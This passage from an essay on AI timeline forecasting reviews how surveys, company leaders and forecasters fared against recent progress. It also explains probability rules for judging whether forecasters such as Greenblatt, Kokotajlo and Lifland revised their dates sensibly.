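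The 2054 median doesn't prove that the researchers were careless, since it is compatible with some chance of an early solution. But in the survey a year earlier, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. Together, the surveys suggest that researchers expected AI to be able to do everyone's job before it solved a famous open problem. Instead, AI solved both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis within months of Cotra finding it unclear whether AI could organize a child's birthday party.

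The researchers underestimated how much AI would gain in mathematics from having a computer check its answers. Most jobs will not benefit to the same degree, because reinforcement learning, as Newsroom America notes, is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The miss is therefore only limited evidence that the researchers' other dates are too late. If all their dates were too late by the same proportion, AI that can do every job would be due almost immediately.

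### Company leaders, and the economy

The most optimistic forecasts came from people who run AI companies, and several of those came due too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. The one success was a gold medal for AI at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code. (The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's much older forecast about radiologists.)

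Todd is kinder to the leaders. He suggests that a reader would have done pretty well by expecting whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. Altman's forecast about agents fits this rule, since coding agents became widely useful around the end of 2025. Amodei's forecast fits less well. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) criticizes the forecast for quietly becoming a claim about Anthropic's own code after the deadline passed. In February 2026, Claude Code was still writing only about 4% of the code changes on GitHub.

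The rule is also generous. Its threefold allowance gives a promise of AGI next year three years to come true, and Intelligibberish notes that Musk has made that promise several years running. Neither scorecard is a fair sample, because the ledger is meant to collect the loudest predictions and Todd does not list the ones he had in mind. Still, company leaders were closer than superforecasters on how fast the technology would improve, even though they have an obvious interest in predicting fast progress. Anthropic's prediction of AI on the level of Nobel Prize winners by early 2027 will soon provide a harder test.

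Todd and most of the other forecasters predicted no large change in employment or economic output by now, and so far they have been right. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year in July, but that equals only about a third of one percent of the American economy, and some of it comes from abroad. AI revenue can beat forecasts for several years before it is large enough to show up in national statistics.

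### From benchmark accuracy to transformative dates

Among the 421 forecasters, those with late dates for AGI predicted the year's benchmark results about as well as those with early dates. The two kinds of forecast therefore seem to depend on different knowledge, so a good record on next year's benchmarks probably doesn't make a forecaster's AGI date more believable. For example, someone can predict every score correctly while doubting that benchmarks measure the right thing.

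Recent tests of ordinary work give the doubt some support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In September METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks that are easy to verify, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

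The gap between benchmark results and real work should push back forecasts of transformative AI, but by how much depends on whether the gap is stable. Naam calculates that extrapolations of METR's chart give 80% horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI finds on its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google finds. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November, they would be about 18 months behind the chart. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the delay would be longer and nobody could estimate it from the benchmark trend.

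Other kinds of task show gaps of similar size. In January METR (2026) noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR has found similar exponential growth in the fields it has compared, but from different starting points. This makes a lag of a few years behind software more likely than one of several decades, at least for tasks that METR can score. Progress in managing people or choosing a research direction may not follow the same pattern.

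When her ten tasks ran ahead of schedule, Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She expected the ten tasks to run ahead of messier work because she had picked them partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Forecasters also get no practice at predicting transformative thresholds. They can learn from a bad benchmark forecast within a year, as Todd did, but AI research has not yet been fully automated, so they can't check their dates for it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises the same problem for AI systems that make forecasts. These systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill fades on other kinds of questions.

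## How far one result should move a forecast

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI research will be fully automated, but we can check whether a forecaster has revised it sensibly, because probability theory limits how a forecast should change over time. The same limits apply to AI forecasts as to election forecasts.

### The average of tomorrow's forecasts

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely they are to end up holding each one. If that average is higher than today's probability, the forecaster already expects to raise it and should do so now.

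People often shorten this to the claim that nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. FutureSearch made this claim in a 2026 post, after finding that every forecaster in its comparison who revised between January and April had moved their dates earlier. The post's author then admitted to having a feeling about the direction of their own next revision.

In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why it can be rational to predict the direction of an update. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that reading the result will make them more confident. The likely small rise to 100% balances the unlikely large fall to zero, so the expected change is zero.

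The probability a forecaster gives for AI arriving by a fixed date should equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 and a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. When 2026 ends, there is a 10% chance that AI has arrived, which raises the 2029 probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it hasn't, which lowers it to 50%. The weighted average is still 55%. The forecaster will probably lower the 2029 probability when 2026 ends, but has no reason to lower it in advance. This rule applies only to the probability for a fixed date, so a median date can move later every year without breaking it.

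The rule also limits how likely a large change can be. Carlsmith points out that you should never give more than a 50% chance to your probability ever doubling, or more than 10% to it ever rising tenfold. In August 2026 Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. In November he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would more likely than not arrive by the end of 2027. If his August forecast implied about a 15% chance of that, he should have allowed at most a 30% chance of ever passing 50%, so his revision was large but not absurd.

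A predictable rise can also be legitimate. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat has an 80% chance of reaching a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign on the way will say so. There is therefore an 80% chance that no sign appears and the risk rises to 10%. The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who thinks AI research will probably be automated by 2028 but that superintelligence will probably not follow soon. Their probability of early superintelligence should rise gradually as automation approaches. If it jumps to 50% when automation arrives on schedule, they have either learned something new about what follows automation or never believed their earlier figure.

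Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. He had put a 5% chance on an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance on the advanced AI that could cause one, which implied a less than 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed. He realised he would be far more worried than that when facing such a system, so 5% was too low. Forecasters of dates can run the same check by writing down beforehand what they would believe after each possible result, as Kokotajlo partly did in January 2026.

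### A test for changing your mind too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the rule into a test that requires no knowledge of the subject. The two economists measure movement by squaring each change in a probability *p* and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and zero when the forecaster is certain. On average, the two should match:

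*average movement = average fall in p(1 − p)*

People who change their minds a lot should also be learning a lot, because on average, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty. For a single change from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*), which averages zero because the average value of *q* has to be *p*.

Consider a forecast that two coin tosses will both land heads, with its movement measured as the sum of its squared changes. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

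Here is an invented forecaster who becomes pessimistic about an early date and then changes their mind:

| Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Whole path | 0.19 | fell by 0.01 |

Movement is 19 times the fall in uncertainty. All the excess comes from the last two steps, when the forecaster moves back towards 50%. The first drop is as big as the final rise, but it reduces uncertainty by as much as it adds to movement.

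One such path proves very little, because sensible forecasters sometimes get misleading news and later have to reverse a revision. For a question that starts at 50% and is eventually settled, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a consistent forecaster's movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. The path in the table has a movement of 0.19, far below that limit. Luck averages out over many questions. Across 200 independent questions that start at 50%, a consistent forecaster's total movement should be about 50, and at least 95% of the time it will be between 14.6 and 85.4. For their main test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 16 paths like the one in the table.

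Researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% too much on average. People whose forecasts moved more than others' on one question tended to move more on other questions.

AI timelines provide hardly any suitable data, because few forecasters have given several probabilities for the same date. Greenblatt is one who has. He gave full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 a 25% chance in January 2025, 15% in August and about 26% the next spring. His movement, the sum of his squared changes, was 0.022, which is too much given that his uncertainty rose slightly. But it would take more than 130 independent records of this size to reach a total movement of 3, and forecasters who all read METR's chart are not independent.

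Most forecasters publish only a date, which is even harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin show that if you don't know how uncertain a person was, any series of expected values could have come from someone perfectly consistent. A two-year revision is large if the forecaster's range covers three years and small if it covers 40. The AI Futures Project said in April 2026 that it planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. Giving the probability for the same date each time would make those revisions much easier to judge.

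Uncertainty can also grow for good reasons. After the AI Futures Project announced its model in December 2025, a reader asked whether another year of data should make the forecast more certain. An author replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". But the forecast might widen if AI began to look further off, because computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years, which spreads out the possible dates.

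### Five ways to revise a date

The forecasters who moved their dates in 2025 and 2026 used five main methods:

| Method | Example | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Refit a trend | METR's enlarged task set shortens the estimated doubling time | Why the trend changed, and whether it will change again |
| Change a judged setting | Kokotajlo cuts the time horizon needed for AC from three years to one | Any measurement of how big the change should be |
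| Grade a scenario's pace | *AI 2027* runs at 65% of its schedule, later 75% | Whether later stages will run late in the same proportion |
| Discard contradicted model runs | Keep only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | Errors in the data, and anything the model can't represent |
| Use unaided judgement | Karpathy expects useful AI employees in about a decade | Any explicit link between the evidence and the date |

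Refitting a trend is the easiest method for outsiders to check, but it can break the expectation rule. By August 2025, each new estimate of the time horizon's doubling time had been shorter than the last, so anyone who extended only the latest figure would have moved their forecast earlier every time. If they thought growth would keep speeding up, they should have included that in their first forecast. Greenblatt wrongly expected the pace to ease, but he did forecast how the trend would change.

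A forecaster who sets a parameter by judgment can account for things no benchmark measures, such as how useful a model feels, but may also react to something they already expected. Carlsmith recalls opening a paper about 25 AI characters in a simulated town and feeling that he was more likely to be living in a simulation. A friend had told him months earlier that such experiments were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, which could be the same mistake if he had already expected a model that good. Carlsmith usually trusts his reaction to seeing something up close more than his earlier opinion, so his remedy is to anticipate that reaction.

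Grading a scenario uses evidence that a single trend leaves out, such as revenue and computing power. But a forecaster who expects the pace to keep rising, as it did between February and August 2026, should already be using a higher figure.

Discarding runs is closest to the textbook way of learning from data, because the assumptions that best predicted the result appear in the most remaining runs. It works if the data are right and at least some runs resemble the real world.

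Judgement can allow for the faults of the other four methods, but outsiders can't tell how. In December 2025, Kokotajlo followed his model over his intuition, which favoured earlier dates. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked why anyone else should trust his thoughts if he didn't trust them himself. His later forecasts have moved towards his intuition, but one case is little evidence for whether to trust the model or the intuition next time.

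### A result the model gave less than 4%

Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' August model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to the 1.7x speedup that METR's November report implied. A surprising result counts against a model only to the extent that another model predicted it better.

Suppose a forecaster gives the August model an 80% chance of being right and a rival model 20%. The August model gave the speedup a 4% chance, and the rival gave it 30%. These figures are invented, apart from the 4%, which rounds up the real one. After the speedup happens, the rival's probability is:

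*(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.06 / 0.092 ≈ 65%*

This single result takes the rival hypothesis from unlikely to most likely. If the rival had implied only a 10% chance of the speedup, its probability would have risen from 20% to just 38%, and if it had implied a 4% chance, as the other hypothesis did, its probability would have stayed at 20%.

But METR only estimated the speedup, with a wide range, so a report like this might appear even if the true speedup were smaller. Suppose METR would publish such a report 70% of the time when the speedup is real. The rival's probability then depends on how often METR would publish one when it isn't:

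| Chance of such a report when the speedup is smaller | Rival's probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 30% | 25% |

A modest error rate makes a big difference because the August model gave the speedup such a low probability. If that model is right and the error rate is 15%, five out of six reports of the speedup are false alarms.

The AI Futures Project in effect used the first row when it discarded runs, although its other methods relied less on the exact figure. A lower row is more sensible for anyone who hasn't seen the unredacted report, because outsiders dispute how much of the acceleration came from AI.

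Repeated results make this kind of error less likely. In spring 2026 Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations, but that this "isn't that much of an update by itself", since some models are bound to be large jumps. After a lucky jump, the next model should be closer to the old trend. Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, which is harder to explain by luck.

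How far a result should move a forecast also depends on which hypothesis it is evidence against. The user who replied to tdo in August 2025 called GPT-5's time horizon "strong evidence" against the faster-than-exponential model in *AI 2027*. It was strong evidence against the scenario's steep curve, but only weak evidence against faster-than-exponential growth in general.

Even a genuine surprise doesn't show which part of a forecaster's model is wrong. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think at least one stage is stronger than they believed. If they doubt that AI supplied the labour, they should conclude that research effort improves AI more than they expected. Another possible explanation, which these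 stages leave out, is that Anthropic may have bought much more computing power for experiments.

Davidson concludes that METR's report, taken at face value, is strong evidence that AI research will be automated earlier, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. A shortage of computing power could still slow research later, even if it hasn't yet.

### Whether forecasters react more to fast progress

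Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the METR report "suspiciously asymmetric", noting that some wrote about feeling physically ill. He also lists evidence that points the other way, such as OpenAI's survey of its researchers, which implies a much smaller speedup. Google DeepMind's figures on research automation also look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic.

A forecaster can react more to one result than to another without being biased. If they already thought AI was giving researchers only modest help, OpenAI's survey gave them no reason to change their forecast. But once they accept METR's estimate, the survey becomes surprising and should move their forecast part of the way back.

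To continue the invented example without measurement error, suppose survey answers like those from OpenAI's researchers are twice as likely under the August model as under the rival. The order in which a forecaster reads the evidence then makes no difference. Reading METR's report first moves the forecaster from 20% to 65% on the rival, and the survey brings that down to 48%. Reading the survey first lowers the 20% to 11%, and the report raises it to 48%. Stopping at 65% because the survey was old news, or had seemed unremarkable at the time, would be a real asymmetry, because the report would count and the survey would not.

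Over a longer period, specialists have moved their dates both earlier and later. Jurkovic delayed his median date by a year, largely because of a trial with 16 programmers. FutureSearch found that Benjamin Todd was the only forecaster it tracked who moved to an earlier date during 2025, while Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were among those who moved to later ones. These changes are hard to explain by a constant bias towards early dates, though they would fit a habit of following the latest mood.

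The AI Futures Project published its November revision 11 days before Naam compared the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google, so only the group's next revision should show how much weight it gives to such evidence. Sceptics who accept those companies' internal figures also need a good reason if they dismiss Anthropic's.

### Whether they should have moved months earlier

Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint to Tadepalli's, that many people moved their forecasts too late. He asks, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" This is the expectation rule put as a question, and a forecaster can answer it with numbers.

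Suppose that in August someone gave a 40% chance to an outside investigation finding a large speedup. If it did, they would put the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 at 55%, and otherwise at 15%. Their August forecast should have been 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 15%, or 31%. Someone who said 15% in August and 55% in November was acting in August as if the investigation had no chance of finding a large speedup.

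The real August model was not far from that position, with a figure of under 4%. Anthropic said publicly that month that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. That statement is compatible with 1.1x as well as 1.9x, and Anthropic had an interest in sounding advanced. It still seems to justify giving 1.7x better odds than one in 25, so part of the November revision was overdue.

A track record alone can't settle this kind of dispute. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a forecaster who ignores a piece of evidence can still pass their test, because the forecasts look like those of a sensible person who never saw it. To show that a forecaster was late, you have to examine what they could have known at the time.

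Forecasters may overreact to some kinds of news and underreact to others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A single model release is usually weak evidence about when AI research will be automated. A year of releases, revenue figures and company statements is much stronger evidence, but it arrives piecemeal, so it is easy to underrate the total.

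### Noise, error or a proper response

In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later, mostly because it corrected errors in its model. Those corrections were right even though the project now expects SAR in 2027, close to the faulty model's date for a superhuman coder. If SAR does arrive then, the old model will have been right partly by luck, because its errors pushed the date in the same direction as an unmeasured acceleration would have.

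Greenblatt's swing contains more noise. It depended partly on whether a jump in AI progress came by August 2025 or a few months later, and that timing makes little difference to what AI can do more than three years on. His August revision was still defensible, since he could not know whether the jump was late or would never come, and ten percentage points is not a large change.

Returning to earlier dates in spring 2026 was largely justified, because benchmark trends had met the condition Kokotajlo set in January. The size of his revision is less well supported, because part of it rested on judgement.

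His seven-month revision in August is too small to interpret, given how far other plausible inputs would have moved the results of each of his methods. Mowshowitz also warns that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can greatly change when things happen. A large change in a date may therefore reflect a small change in the forecaster's view of the rate of progress.

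The November revision responded to real news, and forecasters were right to move their dates earlier. How far they moved is harder to defend if they treated the 1.7x speedup as established. Those who allowed for a substantial chance that METR had credited too much of the acceleration to AI should have moved less, and should be ready to move again in either direction when Anthropic's data on experiments become public.
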